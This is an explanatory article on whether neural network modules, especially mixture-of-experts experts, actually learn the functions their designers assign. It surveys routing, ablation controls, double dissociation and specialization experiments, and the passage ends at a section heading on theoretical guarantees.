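# Do Neural Network Modules Learn the Purposes They Were Built For?

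## What does it mean for a module to learn its purpose?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in numbers that represent an image, a sentence or a sensor reading, combines them with the parameters in successive layers, and outputs numbers that represent a label, a steering angle or the probability of each possible next word. The parameters start at random values, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts them using examples. Designers decide how the layers connect, and they often divide a network into modules, which are parts with their own parameters and a defined place in the network. They usually intend each module to do a particular job, such as recognizing objects or planning a route. But training determines what each module actually computes, and this can differ from what the designers intended.

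### How training works

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a language model, a network that predicts text, the usual loss on one word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. If that probability was one half, the loss is 0.69; if it was one quarter, the loss is 1.39. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and each slope tells how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction:

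θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. Training repeats this step on batch after batch of examples. An algorithm called back-propagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the layers, which keeps the method practical even with billions of parameters.

End-to-end training applies this procedure to all modules together. The loss measures only the final output, so nothing checks the output of any single module. The method became standard for good reasons. Glasmachers (2017) criticizes it in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, but grants that it directs every learning step at the final goal and that the older practice of training one layer after another usually gives worse results. He objects that end-to-end training ignores what engineers know about a hard problem, which is the knowledge they use to divide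 it into modules.

### Place, role and function

A module has learned its purpose when its learned function matches its assigned role. The assigned role is the job the designer intends for the module, and the learned function is what the module computes after training, which only measurement can establish. Suppose a robot's control network has a module labelled "planner" whose place in the wiring is between the camera module and the motor module. The designer intends it to compare routes and pick one. After training, it may do that, or it may only compress the camera signal while the motor module does the choosing. If the robot moves the same way in both cases, the loss is the same.

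A wiring diagram shows where a module sits in a network. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) defines a network as modular if its pattern of connections lets one divide it into sub-networks. This structural modularity consists of dense connections within modules and few between them. A common measure of it, Q, is the share of connections that run inside modules minus the share expected by chance. One can compute Q before the network has learned anything.

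A network is functionally modular if its modules do separate work, so that disabling one (called ablation) harms one ability and spares the rest. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) describe a demanding form of this test, the double dissociation, in which damage to part A harms ability X but not Y, and damage to part B harms Y but not X. Recording which parts are active can't establish functional modularity, because two tasks can activate different units and still depend on shared machinery. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) therefore uses ablation to decide whether a proposed division of a network is real, and counts harm to other abilities as well as the intended harm.

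### The mixture-of-experts layer

Most large language models now contain modules with a suggestive name. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that every layer updates. In an ordinary layer, the same feed-forward sub-network processes every token's vector. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces it with several parallel sub-networks, the experts, and adds a small learned component, the router, which chooses a few experts for each token. If x is the token's vector, E_i(x) the output of expert i and g_i(x) the weight that the router gives to that expert, the output of the layer is

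y = Σ g_i(x) E_i(x), summed over the chosen experts only.

For example, a layer might have four experts, and its router might choose two of them for a token with the vector x = (2, 1). (Real vectors have thousands of entries.) The router has one row of learned numbers for each expert. To score an expert, it multiplies that expert's row by the vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products.

| Expert | Router's row | Score | Weight |
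|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, −1) | 0 | not chosen |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.73 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | not chosen |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.27 |

Experts 2 and 4 have the highest scores. The softmax formula turns their scores into weights that sum to 1. Expert 2 gets e²/(e² + e¹), or 0.73, and expert 4 gets 0.27. If expert 2 outputs (4, 0) and expert 4 outputs (0, 2), the layer's output is 0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2) = (2.92, 0.54). Experts 1 and 3 compute nothing for this token, so the error on this token does not change their parameters.

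Mixtral, an open-weight model released in *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024), computes its expert weights this way, choosing two of the eight experts in each layer for each token. Other models apply softmax to all the scores before picking the top few. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) writes out this version, which would give weights of 0.64 and 0.24 in the example. Mixtral has 32 layers, each with its own router and experts, so it has 256 experts in all, and each token passes through 64 of them. The third expert in one layer has no special connection to the third expert in the next, so the phrase "the mathematics expert" would need explaining.

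Nothing in this arithmetic refers to a subject such as medicine or mathematics. The word "expert" comes from earlier work that did aim to divide up the task. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs and colleagues (1991) trained separate networks so that each learned to handle a subset of the training cases, and showed that the procedure split a vowel-recognition task into subtasks simple enough for very small networks. *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (1991) assumes the designer knows in advance that the training cases fall naturally into distinct subtasks, and argues for separate experts because they keep what is learned for one subtask from interfering with another.

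The MoE layer in today's language models goes back to *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), which aimed to save computation. A network with more parameters can absorb more information, but running it also takes more computation unless most of the parameters are unused for any given token. The paper's experts all had the same architecture, and back-propagation trained them jointly with the router. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token. The gap between total parameters and those used per token has since widened. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a November 2026 model described in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion per token. Its router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, and two more experts process every token. Every model above 40 billion parameters that the gallery dates to October or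 November 2026 has MoE layers.

Shazeer's team noticed after training that their experts tended to specialize by syntax and meaning, but they had not required this. According to *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026), developers still track specialization mainly to make sure that the experts do not all converge on the same computation and waste capacity. Lasy and colleagues use the term "Domain Specialisation Hypothesis" for the belief that each expert covers one coherent field, such as medical text or translation between Romance languages. This is often an assumption that readers make about MoE models rather than a promise that their designers made.

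### Five ways to assign a role

Designers who want a module to do a particular job can do more than name it. He et al. distinguish two broad approaches, specifying modularity in the architecture and encouraging it through additional constraints during training. A five-step scale, ordered by how much freedom each step leaves to training, is more useful for judging whether a module will keep to its intended role.

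Naming a module is the weakest step toward giving it a purpose. Glasmachers imagines an artificial brain, trained end to end, with modules labeled visual cortex, auditory cortex, motor cortex and hippocampus. The labels record the designer's intention but are not part of the mathematics, so swapping two of them on the diagram would change no parameter or gradient.

Restricting a module's inputs or connections does change the network mathematically. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two halves of 100 neurons each and gave each half its own image of a handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if they differed. Each half needs only one bit from the other, indicating whether the other digit is odd or even, so the obvious division of labor is for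 each half to identify its own digit. The wiring favors that division but doesn't force it, because the connections between the halves can also carry other information about the images.

A designer can also choose a module's training data. FlexOlmo and Branch-Train-MiX, two methods for building MoE models, split the training text into fields such as mathematics and code, train a separate expert on each field, and merge the experts into one model. Choosing an expert's data constrains it much more than naming it does, but does not determine what it computes. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) object in *EMO* that field labels are ambiguous and hard to obtain for a whole training corpus, and that a fixed list of fields makes the model hard to apply to new ones.

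A loss on the module's own output constrains it even more tightly. In the two-digit network, a designer could add a penalty whenever a half fails to identify its own digit. Ordinary MoE models already apply a loss of this kind to the router, a load-balancing loss that pushes it to use all experts about equally. But such a loss constrains only the quantity it measures, so a router can spread its tokens perfectly evenly and still assign them to experts by criteria no designer had in mind.

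The strongest step a designer can take is to give a module a fixed computation that training cannot change. A Meituan model from November 2026 in Raschka's gallery has 128 "identity experts" in addition to 768 learned ones. An identity expert returns its input unchanged, whatever the training data. The router still learns which tokens to send to these experts, so the designer knows exactly what they do but not what the rest of the network will use them for.

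The order is only rough. A very narrow connection between two modules may constrain them more than a loss term with very little weight in the total loss.

### What training can produce

The possible results are easier to compare on a task whose correct division is known. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) made such tasks in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* In the simplest, each example contains two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a marker c that shows which of several rules applies. Each rule combines the inputs with its own coefficients: y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂. The networks have as many modules as there are rules, so ideally each module would handle one rule. A grid shows how active each module is on each rule.

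In the best case, a module's function matches its role. One version of the networks ensures this by using the strongest step on the scale for its routing. The marker itself selects the module, so each module works on a single rule.

A module's learned function can also be finer-grained than the role it was built for. Experts in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, for example, may specialize in parts of speech rather than subjects like mathematics or health. When Wang, Bhagia and Min grouped tokens by how a standard MoE model routed them, the groups corresponded to categories like prepositions, proper names and definite articles.

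Two modules may swap functions. Béna and Goodman allow for this in their measure of specialization. Let M(n, n) be how well half n does on its own digit and M(n, 1−n) how well it does on the other half's digit. The score is

[M(n, n) − M(n, 1−n)] / [M(n, n) + M(n, 1−n)]

and it runs from 1, when a half specializes fully in its own digit, through 0, when it favors neither, to −1, when it specializes fully in the other's. A swap need not cost any accuracy. It matters to people who rely on the labels, for instance to switch off one ability and keep another. Where modules have no labels, as in the rule-based tasks, a swap makes no difference at all.

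A function may be spread over several modules, so that no single module performs it. In the standard MoE model just mentioned, the tokens of a single document were scattered across many of the routing groups. For example, the model routed the prepositions in an article about medicine differently from the proper names, instead of sending the whole article to a medical expert.

Finally, a network may hardly use one of its modules. One grid in Mittal and colleagues' paper shows a module that never activates, while another module covers two rules. Shazeer and colleagues saw a similar collapse in MoE layers. They explain that the experts the router favors early get more training and improve faster, which leads the router to favor them more. Several of these outcomes can occur in one network at once, as in the grid, and an observer cannot use the accuracy of the network's final output to tell which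 have occurred.

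## How can we tell what a module has learned?

A network's final accuracy doesn't reveal what a module does, so researchers have to examine the module itself. They can count which inputs reach it, decode information from its activations (the numbers it produces while the network runs), remove it, run it alone, or swap it or its signals between contexts. These methods are listed roughly from weakest to strongest. Counting and decoding only observe the network, while the others change it and so can show what depends on the module.

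### Counting and decoding

The easiest method is to count which inputs a module processes, especially in an MoE model, where a router assigns each token to experts. Researchers can run medical and legal text through the model and record which experts process each token. If an expert handles 30% of the medical tokens and 2% of the legal ones, the router selects it more often for medical text. But the count doesn't show what the expert does with those tokens, or whether the model would answer medical questions worse without it. The router may also be responding to a feature that is common in medical text, such as Latin word endings, rather than to the medical subject matter.

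Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether routing statistics predict which experts matter. They used three MoE models and four statistics, including how often the router picks an expert and how much weight it gives that expert on average. At each of 200 positions in a text, they separately removed the active experts that scored highest and lowest on a statistic, and compared the damage to the model's prediction of the next token. If the statistic were a good guide, removing the highest-scoring expert would do more damage. None of the 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model reliably showed this difference. The test removed only one expert for one token at a time, so the statistics may still be informative about larger groups of experts.

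To decode information from a module, a researcher trains a simple formula, often a linear regression, to predict some fact about the input from the module's activations. If the formula works, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* gives a clear example. The researchers trained ten small recurrent networks, which update their activations step by step, to report either the motion or the color of a stimulus. Each network received noisy evidence about both, plus a signal that indicated which to report. Regression found one weighted combination of neurons that tracked motion well (explaining 77% of the variance) and another that tracked color about equally well. Yet when the researchers erased either combination while the network ran, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

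### Ablation and its controls

Ablation directly tests whether a model depends on a module, but the result can vary with the method. Zeroing an expert's output in an MoE model leaves the token with nothing in its place. If the expert is blocked in the router instead, the router picks another expert, and the harm may differ.

Removing almost anything from a network does some harm, because later layers then receive inputs unlike those in training. This disrupts some tasks more than others, so removing a supposed arithmetic module might hurt arithmetic only because arithmetic is easily disrupted. To rule this out, a researcher needs to compare the damage with that caused by removing the same number of randomly chosen modules, over many random draws.

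*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) adds a control for another mistake, which is taking experts that serve question answering in general for experts that store a particular fact. For each question, the researchers looked for experts that store the relevant fact and picked out between 1 and 25. Besides removing random sets of the same size, they removed the experts for one question and then asked the model a different one. The model would fail that question too if the experts served question answering in general.

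A module that is responsible for one ability should also leave other abilities alone when a researcher removes it. The selectivity ratio measures this:

selectivity ratio = largest off-target harm / on-target harm

On-target harm is the loss in the ability the module supposedly serves, and off-target harm is the loss in any other ability tested. A ratio of 0 means no other tested ability declined, while a ratio of 1 means some other ability declined just as much. The table gives an example with invented numbers, in which a researcher removes four modules at a time from a network of 64. The entries are percentage points of accuracy lost.

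| Modules removed | Arithmetic | Translation | Grammar | Selectivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Arithmetic" modules | 30 | 6 | 3 | 6/30 = 0.20 |
| "Translation" modules | 15 | 20 | 4 | 15/20 = 0.75 |
| "Grammar" modules | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0/1 = 0 |
| Four random modules (average) | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2/8 = 0.25 (for arithmetic) |

Removing the "arithmetic" modules harms arithmetic far more than removing random modules does, and barely affects the other two abilities. Removing the "translation" modules harms translation, but it harms arithmetic almost as much. The "grammar" modules have a perfect ratio, but removing random modules harms grammar just as much, so there is no evidence that these four modules play a special role in grammar. The last row shows why the ratio is not enough by itself. Random modules look selective for arithmetic only because arithmetic is the most fragile of the three abilities.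 In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) therefore required both a ratio of at most one third and more harm than random removal when they tested groups of experts in a large model, Command A+.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists, who study what brain damage does to the mind, have long faced the fragility problem. They can't choose where a stroke damages the brain, and they have no random control. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk but not run. Both use the knee, but running strains it more.

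A double dissociation, in which a second patient shows the opposite pattern, seems to solve the problem. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, cites two patients with reading disorders. KT could read every regular and invented word on the test but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint", which does not rhyme with "mint". WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. If the ability to read one kind of word were simply easier to damage, both patients should have had more trouble with that kind. Many researchers concluded that the brain has two reading modules, one for whole words and one for spelling rules.

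Plaut (1995) challenged this kind of inference with a network that learned to map the spellings of 40 words to their meanings and then to their sounds. The network represented meanings with 98 features, and concrete words had more active features than abstract words. "Clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and helped them settle on the right pattern. Removing connections between the letters and the next layer mainly impaired the network's reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired its reading of concrete words. Two patients show the same contrast. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. But Plaut's network had no separate modules for abstract and concrete words. It used both sets of connections for all words, and relied more on the clean-up units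 for concrete words, which had richer meanings.

Individual networks varied a lot in how they responded to damage. According to Malharin and colleagues, random damage to either of Plaut's two sets of connections could produce either deficit. They found something similar in a simpler network with only letter units and meaning units. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and randomly removed 10% to 80% of the connections. Damage between letters and meanings usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies showed the reverse.

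Bullinaria thinks the disagreement with Plaut is mostly about the word "module", because the two places Plaut damaged do contribute differently to the two kinds of words. Bullinaria also warns that small networks can produce double dissociations by accident, because a single neuron can make a large difference. In simulations by Bullinaria and Chater, these accidental dissociations disappeared as the networks grew.

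People who study artificial networks can avoid part of this problem by repeating a lesion in many copies of a network and reporting the average, instead of comparing two striking patients. Averaging removes the chance reversals, but it doesn't remove the real difference between Plaut's two sets of connections. A double dissociation is good evidence that two parts contribute unequally to two abilities, but it doesn't show what either part computes. Labeling the clean-up units "the concrete-word module", for example, would misdescribe what they compute.

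### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried lesion studies on a system that engineers already understand completely. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, and ran three video games on it (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). Then they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling the transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases, stopped all three games in 1,560, and stopped only some of the games in the other 385.

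Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but none was specialized for a game. The transistors help carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and a game fails when it relies on an operation that no longer works. Yet a transistor necessary only for Donkey Kong has a perfect score of 0 on the selectivity ratio, and together with one necessary only for Space Invaders, it makes a double dissociation. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat one mathematical operation at every step. Their problem was largely the choice of abilities to test, since playing Donkey Kong is not a distinct operation inside the chip. Doing mathematics may not be a distinct operation inside a language model either.

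### How redundancy hides a function

Ablation can also miss a module's function. If two people throw rocks at a bottle and either rock would break it, the bottle still breaks when one thrower is removed. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that such cases are very common in neural networks, because many neurons in the same layer have similar effects.

In a second experiment, Engmann and colleagues used OLMoE, an MoE model that sends each token to eight experts per layer, and removed up to seven of the eight in one layer. In the early and middle layers they tested, removing all seven raised the average loss by less than 0.083, which is like multiplying the probability of the correct token by 0.92. In the last layer, the loss rose by 0.431, which is like multiplying that probability by 0.65. Someone who ablated a single expert in an early layer would probably conclude that it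 does nothing, and the random control would look just as harmless.

The rest of a network can also compensate for a removed part. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model (attention layers move information between tokens) and found that another attention layer then had a larger effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found imperfect, noisy compensation even after the removal of single attention heads, the parallel units within such a layer. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers a different explanation for some of this. Some heads already counteract others in the intact model, and if they do so less once those others are removed, the change can look like repair. Either way, the harm from an ablation can understate what the removed part contributed. One way to find backups is to remove the main component first, then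 check which further ablations have become more harmful.

### Running a module alone and exchanging its signals

Two duplicate modules can each look useless under ablation because the other can still do the job. To detect this, researchers can run one module alone by replacing the output of every other module with a fixed value, then check whether the ability survives. It is easier to train a small readout on the module's output, but this has the same weakness as decoding, since the readout may use information that the rest of the network ignores.

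A module can fail this test and still have an important function. In Béna and Goodman's two-digit network, neither half can solve the whole task alone, because each needs one bit from the other (whether the other's digit is odd or even). But a half may still be able to identify its own digit.

Replacing a module's message with one recorded on a different input can test what information the message carries, whereas an ablation can show only that the message matters. Suppose the two-digit network is supposed to name the left digit when the two parity bits match, and the right half is meant to send the left half only its parity bit. A researcher shows the network a 3 on the left and a 5 on the right, but replaces the right half's message with one recorded when its digit was a 7. Since 5 and 7 are both odd, the left half should behave as before. If it doesn't, the message contains more than the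 designer intended. If the researcher instead inserts a message recorded for an 8, the left half should behave as if one digit were odd and the other even.

Researchers can also move a whole module into another network. If the module works there, it very likely does a self-contained job. A failure may only mean that the two networks encode their signals differently, since end-to-end training doesn't require them to use the same code. Jonas and Kording describe a related standard for neuroscience, in which we understand a brain region when we can describe it accurately enough to replace it with a synthetic part.

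### Modules made of directions

All of these methods require the researcher to decide what counts as a part, and single neurons can be the wrong choice. For example, two neurons might have activations a = m + c and b = m − c, where m is evidence about motion and c is evidence about color. Removing either neuron damages both kinds of evidence. But (a + b)/2 equals m and (a − b)/2 equals c, so removing the first combination erases motion and keeps color. Such a combination is a direction in activation space, which has one axis per neuron, and several directions together span a subspace.

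*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, from October 2026, is a search for modules of this kind. The researchers trained a mathematical map that rearranges a layer's activations into one block for each of two functions and a third block for everything else. They compared three kinds of map:

- A permutation only sorts neurons into groups, so it works only if single neurons specialize.
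- A rotation can combine neurons but preserves distances and angles.
- A general invertible map can also stretch and skew the space.

In the recurrent networks, researchers trained the map so that each block contained enough information for its own task. They then erased one block at every time step, converted the rest back into ordinary activations, and measured accuracy on new trials. On-target harm is the accuracy lost on the erased block's own task, and off-target harm is the accuracy lost on the other task. The double dissociation index is the smaller of the two on-target harms minus the larger of the two off-target harms, or 0 if the result is negative.

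Erasing a single decoded direction had almost no effect on the motion-and-color networks, but using general maps gave a clear result. The intact networks were 87.2% accurate on both tasks.

| Block erased | Motion accuracy | Color accuracy | Selectivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% | 3.6/36.4 = 0.10 |
| Color | 84.6% | 55.8% | 2.6/31.4 = 0.08 |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% | – |

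The index from these averages is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Permutations and rotations gave almost 0 in the same networks. The separation was incomplete, since both tasks also depended on the remaining activations (last row).

The team also trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 tasks and compared two tasks that share no computation. In networks with the softplus activation function, groups of single neurons already gave an index of 0.59. In networks with tanh, the index was 0 for single neurons, 0.37 for rotations and 0.47 for general maps. A researcher who ablated only neurons would have concluded that the tanh networks had no modules for these tasks.

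A map this flexible could create the separation it finds, so the researchers ran controls. In the motion-and-color networks, random maps with the same amount of stretching had an average index of 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled labels had 0.010. In the 11-task networks, pairs of tasks that share computation never scored above 0.052. These controls are convincing for small recurrent networks. The evidence is weaker for vision models, where the team separated content from artistic style, and for language models, where they separated grammar from meaning. There they checked whether each block could be used to find similar images or sentences, but did not measure what a model can no longer do without the block.

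A function can also be spread across modules that a designer did build. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored the neurons inside the experts of six MoE models by how much they contributed on different kinds of text, such as code, medicine and mathematics. They selected the top 6.25% for each kind. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%. But the neurons for one kind of text were spread over experts that also contained neurons for other kinds. Removing such an expert could harm several abilities at once and give a poor selectivity ratio, even if many of its neurons were specialized.

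## Does a modular structure produce specialized modules by itself?

A modular structure usually does not produce specialized modules by itself. End-to-end training minimizes only the error of the final output, and modules can divide the work in several ways that produce the same output. To test which division training finds, researchers have used small tasks whose correct division they know. Modules specialized reliably when the wiring or the training procedure left few other options, but often did not otherwise.

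### Why the loss leaves roles open

The smallest modular network has two modules in a row, each with one parameter. Module A multiplies its input by a, module B multiplies the result by b, and the correct output is always six times the input. The network has zero error if a = 2 and b = 3, but also if a = 6 and b = 1. In the second solution, module A multiplies by six and module B passes its input on unchanged. A designer who meant A to double and B to triple could not tell from the loss which solution the network had learned.

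The random starting values determine which solution training reaches. For an input of 1, let the loss be ½(ab − 6)². Its slope is (ab − 6)b with respect to a and (ab − 6)a with respect to b, so training with very small steps keeps b² − a² constant. A network that starts at a = 1 and b = 1 therefore ends with both numbers at √6, or about 2.45. One that starts at a = 1 and b = 2.45 ends at about 2 and 3. Many training procedures also penalize the sum of the squared parameters, which breaks the tie between solutions. That sum is 37 for 6 and 1, 13 for 2 and 3, and 12 for the equal split, so the penalty favors the equal split, which the designer did not intend either.

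Larger modules have more freedom. Suppose a perception module in a car outputs a list of numbers A(x), and a braking module B reads it. Let M be any invertible map, meaning a calculation that another calculation, M⁻¹, can undo. If the perception module applies M to its output and the braking module begins with M⁻¹, nothing changes overall:

B(M⁻¹(M(A(x)))) = B(A(x))

For example, the designer may intend the two outputs to be the distance to the next car (20 meters) and the speed (10 meters per second). If M replaces them with their sum and difference, the perception module outputs 30 and 10. The braking module can recover 20 and 10 by taking half the sum and half the difference of what it receives. The car brakes exactly as before, but anyone who reads the first number as a distance is wrong by 10 meters. When the first module ends with a linear layer and the second begins with one, the existing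 weights can absorb a linear M at no cost. A nonlinear step at the boundary leaves less room. With the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, only reordering the numbers and rescaling them by positive factors cancel exactly. (The same freedom causes "reasoning shortcuts" in modules whose outputs have human-readable labels.)

Modules that adapt to each other in this way should work badly when combined with other modules. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in two modular designs, Recurrent Independent Mechanisms and Compositional Recursive Learners. Both worked consistently only when each module was used with the same modules it had been trained with.

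Even with equal loss, these solutions may not be equally likely. Gradient descent may reach some more easily than others, and a clean division of labor between modules may also lower the loss. We need experiments to find out how often training produces the intended solution.

### Experts that compete for tasks

One of the earliest experiments, published by Jacobs, Jordan and Barto in 1991, was a success. Jacobs and Jordan repeated it with a later design in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*. One of nine objects appears at one of nine places on a simulated retina. The network has to identify the object in the "what" task and the place in the "where" task. Three experts, with 36, 18 and no hidden units (units between input and output), receive the image and a signal that indicates the current task. A gating network, the ancestor of today's routers, receives only the task signal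 and sets each expert's weight.

The "where" task is simple enough for an expert without hidden units, so the best division gives it to the third expert, which has none, and gives the "what" task to one of the two large experts. The networks always reached this division, although one large expert could have learned both tasks, or the two large experts could have taken one each. *Discovering Structure-Function Relationships in a Competitive Modular Connectionist Architecture* also describes how experts tend to win the tasks that suit their structure.

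The training procedure has a lot to do with this result, because it compares each expert's own output with the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is 6, and two equally weighted experts output 2 and 10. Their average is 6, so a loss on the combined output is zero, although both experts are wrong. The competitive procedure counts both errors. It then divides the responsibility for each example according to how well each expert did:

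share of expert i = g_i exp(−e_i/2σ²) / Σ g_j exp(−e_j/2σ²)

Here g_i is the gate's weight, e_i is the expert's squared error, and σ sets the scale for errors. For two experts with equal weights and squared errors of 1 and 4, the shares are 0.82 and 0.18 when σ is 1. Training corrects each expert in proportion to its share and moves the gate's weights toward the shares. The expert that does better on an example therefore learns more from it, and soon handles that kind of example alone.

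The task signal also helped, because the gate received nothing else and so could not assign experts by object or by place. In a further test, six experts learned to control a robot arm that carried various payloads, and the gate received each payload's identity but not its mass. The experts still divided the payloads into mass categories, such as light, medium and heavy, so competition can produce a useful grouping that nobody supplied. But the MoE layers in today's language models add up their experts' outputs before the error is computed, and their routers receive no task signal, so this early success is weak evidence about those layers.

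### Networks that fail to find the rules

Mittal and colleagues tested what happens when training has to find the division through the combined output. They compared four designs on their rule-based tasks, in which a marker shows the rule for each example and the modular designs have one module per rule:

- A monolithic network is one large network that receives the inputs and the marker.
- In a modular network, each module receives the inputs and the marker, and outputs both an answer and a confidence score. The scores determine how much each answer counts.
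- In a "modular-op" network, the marker alone determines how much each answer counts, but training still has to learn which module should handle which rule.
- In a network with ground-truth routing, the marker directly selects one module per rule.

The team trained about 20,000 networks with 2 to 32 rules, in five sizes and with three types of module (feed-forward, attention and recurrent). Every training step used new data, so a shortage of examples can't explain a failure.

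They measured two problems separately. Collapse means that some modules do little or nothing. If R is the number of rules and p(m) is module m's average share of the activity, the worst-case measure is 1 − R × min p(m). Poor specialization means that the modules don't correspond to the rules. One measure of it is the distance between the grid of activations and the nearest grid in which each rule has its own module. Another is 1 − I/log R, where I is the mutual information between modules and rules, or how much the active module reveals about the rule. A further test varies how common each rule is and checks whether the use of the modules changes to match. For all of these measures, 0 is best. Here is how two of them work for four equally common rules:

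| Division of labor | Activity of the four modules | Worst-case collapse | 1 − I/log R |
|---|---|---|---|
| One module per rule | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 0 |
| One module idle, one covers two rules | 25%, 25%, 0%, 50% | 1 | 0.25 |
| Every module equally active on every rule | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows why a load-balancing loss, which Mittal and colleagues suggest as one possible remedy, can't ensure specialization by itself.

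Networks with ground-truth routing performed best in most comparisons, and their advantage was largest with many rules. Ordinary modular networks beat monolithic ones, but often only by a small margin, and with few rules the monolithic networks were sometimes better. The modular networks specialized more than networks with random routing, but much less than those with ground-truth routing. Collapse and poor specialization both worsened as the number of rules rose from 2 to 32. Letting the marker alone control the routing helped only slightly.

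This failure differs from the tie between 2 × 3 and 6 × 1 because the modular networks could represent the correct division and it would have lowered their loss, but gradient descent did not find it. A designer therefore can't assume that a module will take on its role just because that would improve the whole network's performance. The team did not tune the training settings for each design, so better settings might narrow the gap. They would have to narrow it most for tasks with many rules, where specialization helps most.

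### How few connections does specialization need?

Mittal and colleagues' modules all received the same inputs. Béna and Goodman's two-digit network has a stronger built-in division, because each half receives its own digit. Their 2021 preprint became a longer journal article, Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. In its main experiment each half is a recurrent network of 25 neurons, with dense connections inside and a fraction p of the 625 possible connections in each direction between the halves. For this design, the measure of structural modularity is

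Q = ½ × (1 − p)/(1 + p)

and it can't exceed 0.5. The table gives some values.

| Connections in each direction | p | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 1 | 0 |
| 63 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.498 |

Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways after training. For probing, they trained a separate small network to identify one digit from one half's activations. For ablation, they trained a readout to identify the digits from both halves together, then masked one half and recorded which digit the readout could no longer identify. For correlation, they kept one digit fixed, varied the other, and measured how similar a half's activations stayed.

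They put every measure on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1. For each half of the network, they then subtracted the score for digit 1 from the score for digit 0. Suppose a probe of the first half identifies digit 0 with 95% accuracy and digit 1 with 50%. Since chance is 10%, the rescaled scores are 0.94 and 0.44, and the difference is 0.5. If the second half's scores are reversed, its difference is −0.5. The network's specialization is half the gap between these two differences, which is 0.5 here. It would be 0 if both halves scored higher on the same digit by the same amount.

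All three measures were low in networks with Q just above 0.4, which researchers would normally consider very modular, and rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. In the 2021 preprint, which used larger halves, two of the three measures rose only when p was below about 0.01. This may be because the halves can exchange far more information than the task requires. As the table shows, a network with Q = 0.41 has 63 connections in each direction. Each can carry a graded signal at every time step, but the task requires only one bit. The loss doesn't penalize exchanging more, and accuracy rose with the number of connections, so training could improve accuracy by using them.

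Specialization also depended on conditions other than sparse connections. It fell when the two digits were often the same, since information about one digit then helps to identify the other. It rose when the halves handled different sets of letters instead of the same ten digits. Smaller halves specialized more, especially when each half received both images. In that case, a half with too few neurons to identify both digits specialized in one. A bottleneck of five neurons before the output also increased specialization.

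When each half had its own output and the more confident half determined the answer, measured specialization fell. One half often became the main source of the answer, using information about both digits, while the other supplied context. Béna and Goodman point out that this is also a division of labor, though their measures don't detect it.

A half's specialization could also change while the network ran. When the halves began to exchange signals over many connections, specialization dropped at once. If noise made the images harder to read, specialization kept dropping, because each further exchange brought new information. If only one digit had appeared so far, both halves temporarily specialized in that digit. A single measurement at the end of a run would not show these changes.

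Probing and ablation both depend on an added readout here, so they are better evidence of whether information leaks between the halves than of how the halves divide the work. But leakage alone is enough to make a design fail if it relies on one module not having another's information.

### When can theory guarantee a division?

Two mathematical studies give conditions under which modules must end up with the right functions. The conditions are strict.

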